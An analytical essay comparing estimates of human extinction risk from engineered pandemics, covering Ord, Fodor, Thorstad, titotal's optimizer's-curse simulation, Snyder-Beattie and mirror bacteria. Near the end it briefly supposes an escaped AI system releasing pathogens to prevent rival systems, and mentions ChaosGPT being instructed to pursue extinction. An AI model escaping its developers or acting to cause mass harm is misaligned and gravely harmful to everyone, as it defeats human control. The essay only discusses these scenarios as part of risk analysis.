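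Ord thinks the risk is much higher mainly because someone may be trying to cause harm. Natural selection favours deadlier germs only if killing the host helps them spread, but a weapon designer can aim for mass death directly. Ord describes three groups who might engineer a pathogen: scientists doing risky research, states preparing for war, and small groups who want to kill everyone. Each group has more destructive aims than the one before it, but fewer resources.

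**Laboratory research.** In gain-of-function research, scientists deliberately make pathogens more infectious or more lethal to learn what nature might produce. Ord worries that such pathogens could escape. In his chapter on future risks, he describes how smallpox escaped from a British laboratory in 1978, a year after the last natural case, and killed one person. In 1979 a Soviet weapons laboratory accidentally released anthrax that killed at least 66 people. Foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a British high-security site in 2007, and leaked again two weeks after the site got its licence back. Ord thinks a pathogen that could cause a pandemic will eventually escape from one of the most secure laboratories, but he adds that laboratories disclose too little about accidents for anyone to know how often they happen.

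These cases show that containment fails, but none of them came close to threatening humanity. In the 2020 interview, Ord says he doesn't think much of the existential risk comes from this kind of research. The altered pathogens are still fairly similar to wild ones, so even an escaped one would be very unlikely to kill everyone. Although the laboratory accidents take up much of the chapter, they contribute little to the one in 30.

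**State weapons programmes.** Fifteen countries are known to have had biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union's was the largest, with more than 9,000 scientists and over a dozen secret laboratories at its peak. Ord found no evidence that any state had tried to make a pathogen that could threaten the whole species. In the EA Global conversation, he says a state might want one to deter attacks. The Soviet Union had a nuclear system for the same purpose, meant to retaliate even after an attack had destroyed its command centres.

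One reason to doubt that this would happen is that a state at war would try hard not to infect its own people, as Koehler points out. Ord suggests that this danger, along with the practical difficulty of using biological weapons, may explain why they have killed so few people compared with natural disease. He also suggests that the record may be too short to include the rare events that cause most deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie based their power-law calculation on this idea, but Ord uses it only to warn that past averages may be too low.

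Ord told Wiblin and Koehler he guessed that, over the century, small groups who want to kill everyone account for more of the one in 30 than states do. They may be the least likely source now because they have the fewest resources, but he expects that to change as biotechnology becomes cheaper and easier to use. Sequencing the first human genome took 13 years and about $500 million. Fifteen years later, sequencing one cost less than $1,000. Two recent breakthroughs in genetic engineering went from leading laboratories to student competitions within about two years.

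The more people who are capable of an attack, the greater the chance that at least one of them wants to carry it out. The formula that turns annual risk into century risk works here too, with people in place of years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one capable person in ten million would want to end humanity. With a thousand capable people, the chance that at least one wants to is 0.01%. With a million it is about 10%, and with ten million it is 63%.

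This is probably the strongest part of Ord's case, but it doesn't establish whether an attack would work. A student who can repeat a published technique is still far from able to end civilisation. The formula also assumes that skill and motive are unrelated, although someone who spends years training in biology may be less likely than average to want everyone dead. Ord's clearest example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, is evidence both for and against his case. It had thousands of members, some of them highly trained scientists, and it wanted to destroy humanity, but it tried to make a biological weapon and failed.

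**Weak controls.** Ord argues that little stands in the way of any of this. When he was writing, the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. It has no effective way to check that countries comply, and the Soviet Union continued its weapons programme for almost twenty years after signing. The treaty also offers little protection against groups that aren't states. Ord reports that companies that make DNA to order checked only about 80% of orders for dangerous sequences. Scientists have also found it hard to restrict publication. If each of them decides alone whether to release a risky result, it can be published even if only the most optimistic one thinks it should be.

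### From argument to number

All of this supports the claim that engineered pandemics are more dangerous than natural ones, and that the danger is likely to grow unless defences improve. But it doesn't show that the risk is 300 times higher rather than 3 or 30 times higher, so Ord relies on judgment for the number.

He does more for two of the other risks in the table. In the interview he divides the risk from nuclear war into a 5% chance of a full-scale war and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential:

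5% × 2% = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000

For AI, he gives a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future:

50% × 20% = 10%, or 1 in 10

These inputs are guesses too, but a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the result. Ord gives no such breakdown for engineered pandemics. A breakdown would need at least the chance of a pandemic that kills a large share of humanity, and the chance that humanity never recovers from it.

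Ord has hinted at the second number, the chance that a catastrophe would be existential. In the EA Global conversation, the philosopher Will MacAskill asked him how a virus could reach people in bunkers and submarines. Ord added remote tribes and researchers in Antarctica to the list, agreed that killing everyone would be really hard, and said that even a catastrophe would probably not be an existential one. If "probably not" means a chance below 50%, his one in 30 implies that the chance of a catastrophe is above one in 15, or 6.7%. If the chance that a catastrophe would be existential is instead one in five, as the 2008 Oxford survey implies, the chance of a catastrophe would have to be about 17%. For comparison, the biorisk experts in the XPT later gave a median of only 3% for an engineered pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100.

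Ord may have had reasons for his estimate that he chose not to publish. When Wiblin asked how far he had to bite his tongue about the worst possibilities, he answered "Quite a lot." A detailed account of how a pandemic could overcome each obstacle to extinction might help someone cause such a pandemic. Ord also says that people shouldn't simply trust those who claim to have heard frightening things. The public can't fully check his estimate because he held something back, and his doing so is at most weak evidence that the estimate is right. Thorstad argues in *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* that Ord doesn't provide enough support for his pandemic figures.

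### What had changed by 2024

COVID-19 spread across Britain and the United States just as the book came out. Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord looked again at climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He concluded that the risk from nuclear war had gone up and several developments had lowered the risk from climate change. For pandemics, he described changes in both directions but gave no new number and didn't say whether the overall risk was higher or lower than one in 30.

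He also distinguishes between estimates that change because people have made the world safer or more dangerous and those that change because people have learned how dangerous it already was. Most of what he says about COVID-19 concerns what people learned.

Some of it was bad news. Ord had expected humanity to unite against a clear threat, and it did for a few months before people divided along the usual national and political lines. He had thought highly of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but felt that neither lived up to its reputation. Biosecurity experts had expected governments to panic, spend heavily and then lose interest. The British and US governments did not even panic, and their spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing.

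Ord's estimates, including the one in 30, assume that near misses will lead people to take the risks more seriously. COVID-19 was not an existential threat, but he calls it a "warning shot", and governments did much less afterwards than he had hoped. By the book's own reasoning, that should move the estimate some way towards the business-as-usual figure, but Ord doesn't make that adjustment. A plainly engineered pandemic might, however, frighten governments far more than COVID-19 did.

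The best news was how quickly vaccines were developed. They had typically taken decades, and experts thought that one for COVID-19 would need at least a couple of years, but several were ready within a year. Faster vaccines shorten the time that people have to hold out by other means, although these were for a natural-looking virus, not one designed to defeat vaccines.

Ord writes that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether the pandemic began with a laboratory escape. He is surprised that so few people seemed to care and that gain-of-function research was continuing much as before. He also says this research was one of the sources of extreme pandemics that worried him most when he wrote the book. That sounds inconsistent with the 2020 interview, where he said that little of the risk came from it, unless he means that such research could cause an extreme pandemic but probably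 not an existential one.

Ord is enthusiastic about two kinds of protective technology. One is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms. Doctors could use it when they can't explain a patient's illness, and health agencies could use it on wastewater to detect a new pathogen spreading before anyone has symptoms. He thinks that if China had had it in 2019, officials would have recognised a new relative of SARS and probably acted quickly.

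The other is cleaner indoor air, through better filters and ultraviolet light that kills germs. Ord was struck by how rarely people caught the virus on planes, which he credits largely to their air systems. Clean air works against many pathogens, including new and engineered ones, and requires little effort from the public. It would also reduce colds and flu, which gives governments a reason to pay for it even if they never think about extinction. When Ord described these measures in 2024, most buildings did not have the equipment.

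Ord then turns to AI, using the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had worked out about 50,000 protein structures when he wrote the book, and AlphaFold has since predicted some 200 million more. Ord sees no direct effect on existential risk from this, but he worries that faster progress across biology may bring new dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare for them.

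Language models worry Ord more directly because they could help people learn how to cause a pandemic, but he writes that this "isn’t a qualitative change in the risk". Biotechnology was already becoming available to people with less skill and simpler equipment, and language models speed that up. He expects future systems to increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers remove these abilities.

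If Ord is right about that, AI's contribution is hard to separate from the rest of his estimate. He makes his case in the book's section on pandemics without mentioning AI, but he already assumes that many more people will gain access to dangerous techniques over the century. If language models only bring that access forward by a few years, most of their effect is already included in the one in 30. If they give the ability to people who would otherwise never have gained it, the number should rise. Ord doesn't say how much of either he expects, so we can't tell from his figures what share of the risk would disappear without AI.

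## Estimates thousands of times lower, and the case for them

Ord's critics accept most of his facts, including that laboratories leak, that the Biological Weapons Convention is weak and that biotechnology is getting cheaper. But they don't think these facts justify an estimate anywhere near one in 30, and some put the risk thousands of times lower.

### Fodor's five steps

James Fodor's 2020 critique of *The Precipice* includes his own estimate. He lists five things that would all have to happen for an engineered pandemic to cause human extinction within a century, and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

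| Step | Fodor's probability |
|---|---|
| A pathogen that could cause extinction is biologically possible | 1% |
| People become able to make it within the next century | 10% |
| Someone actually makes and releases it | 20% |
| Public health measures fail in every major country | 10% |
| Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late | 10% |

The chance of all five is the product:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or 0.0002%

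That is one in 500,000, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's estimate. It is also close to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest figure of 0.00016%, although they started from laboratory accidents.

The first step lowers the result most. Fodor assumes that a population needs at least about 7,000 people to survive in the long run, so a pandemic and its after-effects would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity. The deadliest disease he knows of that passes readily between people kills about 90% of those it infects. Even losses of up to 90% didn't end civilisation in sixteenth-century Mesoamerica. Fodor doubts that war or famine would kill the survivors of a worse pandemic, since countries would be less able to fight and each survivor would have more stored food. He also thinks that the traits such a pathogen would need tend to conflict, so probably no organism could have them all.

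For the second step, Fodor argues that biologists understand far too little to design an organism with whatever properties they choose. For the third, he argues that very few groups want to kill people indiscriminately, and that any such group would have to test its pathogen on large numbers of people, which would be hard to hide. A state could hide more, but he sees little reason for it to want such a weapon. Ord had suggested deterrence as a motive. Deterrence requires a state to show its enemies what it has, and Fodor replies that showing them a pathogen would probably reveal enough for them to prepare a defence.

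Fodor is also fairly optimistic about defences. A successful response in one country would probably prevent extinction. The US death rate from infectious disease fell by about 90% over the twentieth century, and far more researchers try to prevent disease than to cause it. By the time anyone could make an extinction-level pathogen, he expects medicine to have advanced at least as far.

Fodor asks readers not to take his numbers very seriously, but he defends the method because it lets them see each step and disagree with it. That is an advantage over Ord's unexplained one in 30. The visible steps also show how much the answer depends on the inputs. Fodor first judged each step in words, then took "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "unlikely" to mean 10%. Someone who took the same words to mean 5% and 20%, and gave the third step 30%, would get 0.012%, which is 60 times higher. If each of the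 five steps had a 50% chance, the answer would be one in 32, close to Ord's figure.

### Replies to Fodor

One reader pointed out that Fodor estimates only extinction, while Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe, but doubted that this explains much of the gap, because Ord is fairly optimistic about recovery. If Fodor is right about extinction, nearly all of Ord's 3.3% would have to come from pandemics that leave survivors but permanently ruin civilisation. Ord gives little sign of believing that, though someone pessimistic about recovery could.

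Another reply is that Fodor infers too much from natural pathogens. Since evolution doesn't select for killing as many people as possible, the absence of an extinction-level disease in nature is only weak evidence that nobody could make one. Richard Moulange made the general point in an interview with Wiblin: "We can do worse than nature." He compared this to materials, where engineers have made things much stronger than any found in nature.

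A commenter with some background in biosecurity thought Fodor's claim that such a pathogen is very likely impossible was oddly strong, because something evolution can't produce may still be physically possible. They agreed that causing extinction with a pandemic would be extremely hard today, but expected the tools to improve drastically over the next century. Raising Fodor's first step from 1% to 50% to reflect this objection gives 0.01%, the same as the superforecasters' median in the XPT. That is still about 330 times lower than Ord's estimate, so the disagreement over what biology permits can't account for the whole gap.

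The same commenter thought motive was the weakest part of Fodor's case, because the Soviet Union and other states did make indiscriminate weapons, whether or not it was rational. This is a fair criticism, but even if someone were certain to make and release the pathogen, Fodor's estimate would rise only fivefold.

Another reply is that a single chain of steps can leave out other routes to the same disaster, as well as repeated attempts. Fodor's last two steps give a 1% chance that both kinds of defence fail against a given pathogen. If a hypothetical ten pathogens were released over the century, each with an independent 1% chance of getting past both, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. That would raise his total nearly tenfold. The two kinds of defence may also fail together, since a pathogen that overwhelms hospitals and governments would also disrupt vaccine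 research.

The forum post *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* supports Fodor's conclusion by arguing that people in shelters would outlive even a terrible pandemic, a point similar to the one MacAskill put to Ord. The survivors would still have to rebuild, so this is a stronger argument against extinction than against existential catastrophe.

### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

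Thorstad doesn't calculate the risk. In Parts 9 to 11 of his blog series he gives a dozen preliminary reasons to doubt high estimates, and in Part 13 he asks whether Ord's arguments are strong enough to overcome them. He thinks a claim as extraordinary as one in 30 needs extraordinary evidence, and that Ord has to provide it.

Some of his reasons are historical. He makes the familiar points that humanity has recovered from past plagues and that disease rarely causes extinction, and he adds that bioweapons have disappointed their makers. He quotes a leading expert on the Soviet programme who concluded that, in 20 years, it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. He objects that Ord reports the frightening facts about the programme but not how far it fell short.

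Other reasons concern defence. By the end of February 2020, simple measures such as restrictions on movement and contact may have cut COVID-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67. Thorstad also credits vaccines with ending a global pandemic, which they had never done before. But COVID-19 killed a small share of the people it infected, so these successes don't show how well people would keep essential services going during a much deadlier pandemic.

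Thorstad relies heavily on experts who think others have exaggerated the danger. One of his main sources, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014), challenges several "myths" about the field, including the ideas that synthetic biology could be used to design radically new pathogens and that terrorists want biological weapons that cause mass casualties. Jefferson and colleagues expected any real attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than the usual scenarios suggest. They objected to presenting speculation about the future as scientific fact, but not to the speculation itself.

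Their paper is good evidence about the threat in 2014, but Ord's estimate runs into the next century. Steven Byrnes made this his main objection in the comments on Thorstad's post. He wrote that amateur biology in 2085 could be much more dangerous than it is now, and that nobody can have data on it yet. Vasco Grilo, who had shared the post on the forum, answered that vaccines and protective equipment would improve over the same period. He guessed that the risk would rise, but still thought Ord's figure looked too high.

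Thorstad has shown that some qualified people are sceptical of Ord's estimate, but not that most experts are "deeply skeptical" of it, as he claimed. Several readers disputed that claim. ClimateDoc found that the support for it in Part 10 consisted of two papers, with seven authors between them, and a panel of four experts that one of those authors had convened. Another reader, JWS, noted that Thorstad had cited the fall in the superforecasters' median for extinction during the XPT, from 0.1% to 0.01%, but not the rise in the experts' median from 0.7% to 1%.

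One expert did take his side in the comments. Peeter Laas has a doctorate in gene technology and had spent 13 years on a biotechnology advisory board in an EU country. He didn't think the risk could get anywhere near 1% by 2100 unless governments needlessly spread dangerous pathogens and the laboratories to study them. He thought research meant to protect people from these pathogens was the main thing raising the risk. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, replied that the people worried about extinction mostly oppose that kind of research too.

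Some biosecurity researchers reply to sceptics that, like Ord, they can't safely publish everything they know. Thorstad says he suggested they take the unpublished information to a government agency for independent evaluation, and that they refused.

### Thorstad on Ord's two pandemic figures

In Part 13, Thorstad argues that Ord doesn't support either of his estimates, one in 10,000 for natural pandemics and one in 30 for engineered ones. He says Ord's evidence on natural pandemics limits how high the risk could be but doesn't show that it is as high as one in 10,000, and that it might be one in ten billion. He also finds no argument for a particular probability of permanent collapse, which Ord considers the larger part of the remaining risk.

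He adds that nobody thinks 10,000 repeats of the COVID-19 pandemic would include an existential catastrophe. Byrnes called this misleading, because the relevant comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, a few of which might be far deadlier. Byrnes is right about the comparison, but he didn't claim to know how often such diseases would occur or what they would do, so Ord's figure still lacks a supporting argument.

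Thorstad considers Ord's engineered-pandemic threats one by one. Thorstad argues that the record of laboratory escapes may show that a pandemic on the scale of 1918 could start that way, but that such a pandemic wouldn't end civilisation. Ord devotes one sentence to the suggestion that states might build weapons that threaten the whole species as a deterrent, and Thorstad asks why they would want them when they could have nuclear weapons, which are easier to aim.

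Thorstad also rejects Ord's clearest evidence that some capable people want to destroy humanity. In his reading of the research, Aum Shinrikyo did not have that goal. If he's right, Ord's argument from the growing number of people with access to biotechnology would still hold, but it would depend on someone having a motive that is even harder to find in the record. Thorstad thinks the larger gap is in the means, because people who want to end humanity may still be unable to do it.

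Some people who worry about these risks agree that the evidence is mixed. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, calls all four lines of evidence listed in its *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* "equivocal". These are expert alarm, past disasters, advances in biotechnology and numerical extrapolation.

Thorstad doesn't give an estimate. Leading effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, give estimates of 1 to 3.3%, which he describes as "a bit too high". The commenter calebp, who was sympathetic to his conclusion, complained that Thorstad calls Ord's estimate extremely high without justifying that or suggesting another. Someone who finds Ord's arguments worthless should return to the probability they started with, and Thorstad doesn't say what his was. His critique is a good reason to trust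 Ord's one in 30 less, but it helps much less in choosing between 1%, 0.01% and Fodor's 0.0002%.

### Knowing how is not enough

In *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*, a more recent essay about how much AI can add to the danger, a pseudonymous writer argues that the main obstacles to making a biological weapon are materials, equipment, time and practical skill, not knowledge, and that AI can't remove them however intelligent it becomes. Even scientists with funding, training and good laboratories often fail to get ordinary experiments to work.

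Every stage of such a project can fail, and every purchase or unexplained hour in a laboratory can attract attention. The essayist says that several stages fail more than 10% of the time and that the failures compound. In a hypothetical project with 20 stages that each succeed 90% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed on the first try is 12% (0.9^20 = 0.12). Anyone with enough patience and money can repeat failed stages, which raises the overall chance of success, but each repetition costs more money and gives others another chance to notice.

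The essayist considers three kinds of attacker. AI could give an amateur information, but the amateur would still lack almost everything else needed for an attack. A trained scientist with a laboratory could already attempt an attack without AI, but works among colleagues who would probably notice. An AI system acting on its own would have to recruit people who kept the secret, or run a robotic laboratory without anyone realising. The essayist thinks an AI trying to cause harm would find computer attacks faster and easier, and rates biology the least likely route to AI catastrophe they know of.

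In terms of AI-attributable risk, this means removing AI would make most plausible biological attacks only slightly less likely. The essayist says such attacks were about as plausible five years ago. AI can still help people understand procedures and find out why an experiment failed, so the essayist supports sensible safeguards. The essay gives no overall probability and looks only about ten years ahead, so it is a better argument against alarm over current AI systems than against Ord's estimate for a century.

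The essay's weakest claim is that AI is much worse at biological design than people think. According to the introduction to Moulange's interview, scientists used an AI model to design complete genomes for new viruses that infect bacteria, and many were viable. But people still had to build and test them in a laboratory, a step the essayist says AI can't remove.

A reader of the essay replied that it overlooks a future in which AI automates most biological research. People with little understanding of the research and no special talent for laboratory work might then carry out experiments designed by AI, or robots might do so with little supervision. The essay's argument depends on projects being slow, expensive and visible to people who understand them. Widespread automation could weaken all three safeguards.

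### The optimizer's curse

Fodor, Thorstad and the essayist all argue from evidence about biology and the people who might misuse it. The blogger titotal (2026) raised a different objection, which would apply to any list of threats. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, published in June 2026, argues that ranking threats makes the top ones look much worse than they are.

The reason is the optimizer's curse, which means that the top item in a ranking of noisy estimates tends to be overestimated. Suppose one threat has a true probability of 0.25% and another has 1%. If a researcher estimates the first at 2%, eight times too high, and the second at 1.1%, the smaller threat ranks first. Even when the largest threat does rank first, this is often partly because it was overestimated.

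To find out how large the effect might be, titotal simulated a researcher who assesses 100 threats. The simulation first gives each threat a true probability from a power law, the kind of curve that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for attacks and wars. The chance that a threat's true probability is greater than x is:

P(true probability > x) = (x / x_min)^(−(α − 1))

Here x_min is the lowest probability worth considering, set at one in ten million, and α is 2. Threats ten times more dangerous are therefore ten times rarer. The exponent in the 2017 calculations corresponds to α − 1, so this curve falls faster than the 2017 curves. titotal chose a power law because earthquakes, wars, terrorist attacks and many other dangers roughly follow one.

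Next, the simulation multiplies each true probability by a random error:

estimate = true probability × 10^E

E comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, or two orders of magnitude, so about 68% of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth, and overestimates are as common as underestimates. The simulation then finds the threat with the highest estimate and compares that estimate with the threat's true probability.

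Over several thousand runs, the researcher overestimated the top threat's probability by a median factor of about 60,000. Typically, the estimate was roughly 1% when the true probability was closer to one in a million.

Dividing Ord's one in 30 by 60,000 would give about one in two million, which is lower than Fodor's estimate. titotal doesn't do this, and warns that the true factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower. Engineered pandemics also rank below AI in Ord's table. In the XPT, Williams reports, both superforecasters and experts considered them less likely than either AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. But if all 100 threats were equally dangerous, the median overestimate for the second on the list would still be a factor of about 18,000.

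### Where the 60,000 comes from

This result depends mostly on the size of the errors and the number of threats. The top threat's error can't be larger than the largest error on the list. With 100 threats, the median value of that largest error is 2.46 standard deviations above zero. At two orders of magnitude per standard deviation, that is 4.9 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 84,000. The median overestimate can't be higher than this, and titotal's 60,000 is close to it, so under these settings the ranking contains very little information about which threats are dangerous.

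The same calculation gives a ceiling for milder settings:

| Standard deviation of the errors | Ceiling with 10 threats | Ceiling with 100 threats |
|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 6 times | 17 times |
| One order of magnitude | 32 times | 290 times |
| Two orders of magnitude | 1,000 times | 84,000 times |

The top row's half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3, which is close to Ord's own view of his accuracy. If he is right, the curse typically inflates his highest estimate by no more than 6 to 17 times, and his estimate for engineered pandemics by less. But few people would trust anyone's estimates of extinction that much. If Ord and Fodor were estimating exactly the same outcome, at least one of them would have to be wrong by a factor of about 130.

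titotal based the standard deviation of 2 on how much forecasters disagree. Disagreement is only a rough guide to error, because people can agree and all be wrong. The choice of 100 threats is also debatable. Ord's table has far fewer, but titotal argues that the count should include every danger that people looked at briefly and dismissed, since an error might have put any of them on the list.

Flattening the power law reduces the overestimate less. It makes the most dangerous threats stand out more, so errors are less likely to reverse the order. When titotal lowered both the exponent and the standard deviation to 1.5, the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. The effect disappeared only when titotal combined a much flatter curve, ten threats, smaller errors and a strong tendency to underestimate every danger.

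### What the power law assumes

Using the power law means assuming, before looking at the evidence, that very dangerous threats are extremely rare. Under titotal's default settings, only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1%. Among 100 threats, there is about a 0.03% chance that even one is as dangerous as Ord thinks engineered pandemics are.

Suppose a researcher in this simulated world estimates that a threat has a one in 30 chance of ending humanity. The estimate could be accurate, or the true figure could be near one in ten million, the lowest allowed. Errors that large are unusual, so if only the error rate mattered, the estimate would be about 45 times more likely to be accurate. But under the power law, threats near one in ten million are about 330,000 times more common than those near one in 30. Combined, these assumptions favour the lower figure by about 7,000 to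 one, and that result comes almost entirely from the assumptions rather than from anything about the threat itself.

In the comments on titotal's post, Jack_S objected that the model assumes away threats that really are likely and gives the researcher no way to learn from evidence. Jim Buhler questioned where such a starting belief could come from. Someone comparing health charities can doubt an astonishing result after seeing how well hundreds of others have worked, but nobody has a similar record of threats to humanity. titotal concedes that the power law is the part of the argument most likely to fail. Observed power laws describe how often earthquakes or attacks of different sizes happen, while this one has to describe how dangerous entirely different threats are.

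Another commenter, dan.pandori, thought the settings fully explained the result. In the simulation, the true probabilities were mostly within a factor of 100 of one another, while the errors covered eight orders of magnitude. When errors vary that much more than the true probabilities, a huge overestimate is unavoidable. titotal answered with the flatter curve and smaller errors. In one run with those settings, the true probabilities covered seven orders of magnitude, and the top threat was still overestimated by a factor of about 10,000. dan.pandori admitted that the case for smaller errors was weak, but pointed out that combining many people's estimates reduces the noise.

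Averaging helps only if the errors are at least partly independent. titotal thinks many aren't, because the people who rank these threats read and influence one another, so an early mistake can spread. Jack_S replied, about AI, that people had identified the danger separately and often before anyone ranked it, and that later evidence had made it more credible. Neither tested this for engineered pandemics. Ord's one in 30 is one person's judgment, so it doesn't benefit directly from averaging, although his views may reflect what he learned from others.

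The curse also affects comparisons between threats. titotal ran a version with 50 well-understood threats and 50 speculative ones, drawn from the same power law. The errors had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude for the well-understood threats and two for the speculative ones. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times more dangerous than the top well-understood one, but was really about a quarter as dangerous. Ord rates engineered pandemics 33 times as likely as nuclear war to ruin humanity's future. If his estimate for pandemics is much less certain than his estimate for nuclear war, errors of this size could account for the entire difference.

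## The 1 to 3% given by a leading biosecurity funder, and 80,000 Hours' range

Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs biosecurity grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and his programme has given away hundreds of millions of dollars. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1 to 3%, which is close to Ord's estimate. 80,000 Hours, which influences where people work, publishes a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100 for human extinction within a century.

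### What Snyder-Beattie said

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked how likely it was that, within our lifetimes, a biological catastrophe would make everyone want a good mask before leaving the house. Snyder-Beattie first cited an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, of about a 50% chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 in the next 25 years. He then put the chance of a catastrophe that would "actually threaten human survival" at "something like 1% to 3%".

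Wiblin's written summary of the episode describes this as a 1 to 3% risk of "human extinction". Extinction is a narrower outcome, because people can survive a catastrophe that threatens them all. If half of such catastrophes ended in extinction, the risk of extinction would be 0.5 to 1.5%. But Snyder-Beattie himself speaks of a 1 to 3% chance of "extinction from bio" a few minutes later, so it's hard to call the summary wrong. Near the end he changes his wording again, applying the same numbers to a catastrophe "causing an existential risk".

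The period is vague too, because "within our lifetimes" comes from Wiblin's question and Snyder-Beattie doesn't say how many years he has in mind. If it means 50 years, Ord's one in 30 per century is equivalent to about 1.7%, well within the 1 to 3% range. Ord and Snyder-Beattie worked at the same Oxford institute, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

### Why he thinks it could happen

Snyder-Beattie starts with state weapons programmes. He says the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of scientists working on biological weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, and that 40 more years of technology would make the results much scarier. According to the US State Department, Russia and North Korea have active programmes today.

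Wiblin raised the same objection as Koehler, that a contagious weapon could infect the attacker's own people. Snyder-Beattie called this a strong argument but replied, much as Ord had, that a state might keep the weapon to retaliate after an attack. He later weakened this reply by pointing out that a biological weapon makes a poor deterrent, since nobody can test it well enough to know what it would do. His second reply was that the Soviet Union spent heavily on smallpox, which is very contagious, whether or not that was rational. He thinks weapons programmes develop bureaucratic interests of their own and lose touch with strategy. This reply is better, but it shows only that states may build such weapons. Thorstad's evidence that the Soviet weapons disappointed their makers still counts against the idea that such weapons would work.

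He also answers a common argument that disease won't cause extinction, which is that a disease that kills quickly has little time to spread. The argument doesn't apply to diseases that kill slowly. HIV typically takes eight to ten years to cause symptoms, and circulated for more than 50 years before anyone discovered it. HIV isn't airborne, but Snyder-Beattie worries about an airborne pathogen that could spread just as unnoticed. The argument also doesn't apply if people can catch a disease from their surroundings. Fungal infections that persist in the environment have wiped out several species of frog.

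A pathogen might not have to reach everyone, either. Snyder-Beattie compares civilisation to a bicycle, which needs momentum to stay upright, and thinks it would be very hard to rebuild after a collapse.

Snyder-Beattie also worries about AI systems. An AI system that had escaped its developers, but wasn't vastly more intelligent than people, might expect other companies to build more powerful rivals soon. It might release pathogens to prevent this, even if the plan would probably fail. People might also deliberately instruct an AI system to cause human extinction. Someone tried this soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, using it to build a program called ChaosGPT, which made no progress. Wiblin suggested that AI advice might one day let a few dozen people do what once took thousands, and Snyder-Beattie agreed that this was troubling. He doesn't give a probability for any of these possibilities.

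Snyder-Beattie is still fairly optimistic about defence. Germs can't get through walls or good filters, and ultraviolet light and common chemicals kill them. His team's plan combines masks, protected buildings, early detection and new medicines, and Wiblin says they expect it to cut the risk by at least half. Snyder-Beattie also considers attacks on crops or the wider environment much less dangerous than attacks on people. One of his researchers concluded that even if every crop died at once and none ever grew again, the United States could feed its population for 500 years on bacteria grown with natural gas, though Snyder-Beattie admits that the food would be sludge.

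He doesn't say whether the 1 to 3% assumes that anyone carries out the plan. If it doesn't, and the plan halves the risk, the figure would fall to between 0.5 and 1.5%.

### Mirror bacteria

One danger on Snyder-Beattie's list is mirror bacteria, which had received little attention before December 2024, when 38 scientists published a warning about them. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of each of the most important ones. Its DNA is right-handed, and the amino acids in its proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms.

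Immune systems evolved to recognise molecules with the usual handedness. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) explains that some scientists fear mirror bacteria could evade the defences of humans, animals and plants. The bacteria might then persist in soil, dust and infected trees. Snyder-Beattie compares the result to a world in which nobody has an immune system.

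He doesn't expect mirror bacteria to replace ordinary ones. They could use fewer nutrients and would adapt more slowly, because they couldn't exchange genes with other bacteria. But the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check couldn't infect or digest them. He thinks they would probably end up almost everywhere in tiny amounts. Antibiotics wouldn't be enough, since people would need them every day for life, and all US production would cover only about a tenth of Americans.

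Snyder-Beattie thinks that if someone released mirror bacteria tomorrow, the chance of a catastrophe would be more than 10%, but not necessarily more than 80%. Nobody can make the bacteria yet, and his unconditional estimate is far lower. He used to put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1 to 2%, but now says it may be down to 0.25%, because nearly all the scientists in the field have agreed not to create them. He credits that agreement with reducing the risk by a factor of two to four. Dividing his earlier range by those factors gives 0.25 to 1%, so 0.25% is the most optimistic result.

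The conditional and unconditional figures fit together like this:

P(extinction) = P(release) × P(catastrophe if released) × P(extinction if catastrophe)

If every such catastrophe ended in extinction, a total of 0.25% would imply a 2.5% chance of release if the middle term is 10%, or a 0.3% chance if it is 80%. If people sometimes survived, the chance of release would have to be higher. Snyder-Beattie gives no figure for either of the other two terms, so a reader can't tell whether he thinks release is very unlikely or survival fairly likely.

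When Wiblin asked how mirror bacteria would get made if nobody wants them, the funder answered that scientists might get too close to making them before stopping. If they made all the components for other purposes, AI systems might later help someone less careful complete the remaining steps. For now the cost is a serious obstacle. Some scientists put it at about $500 million, while Aum Shinrikyo had roughly $3 million a year for its chemical and biological weapons.

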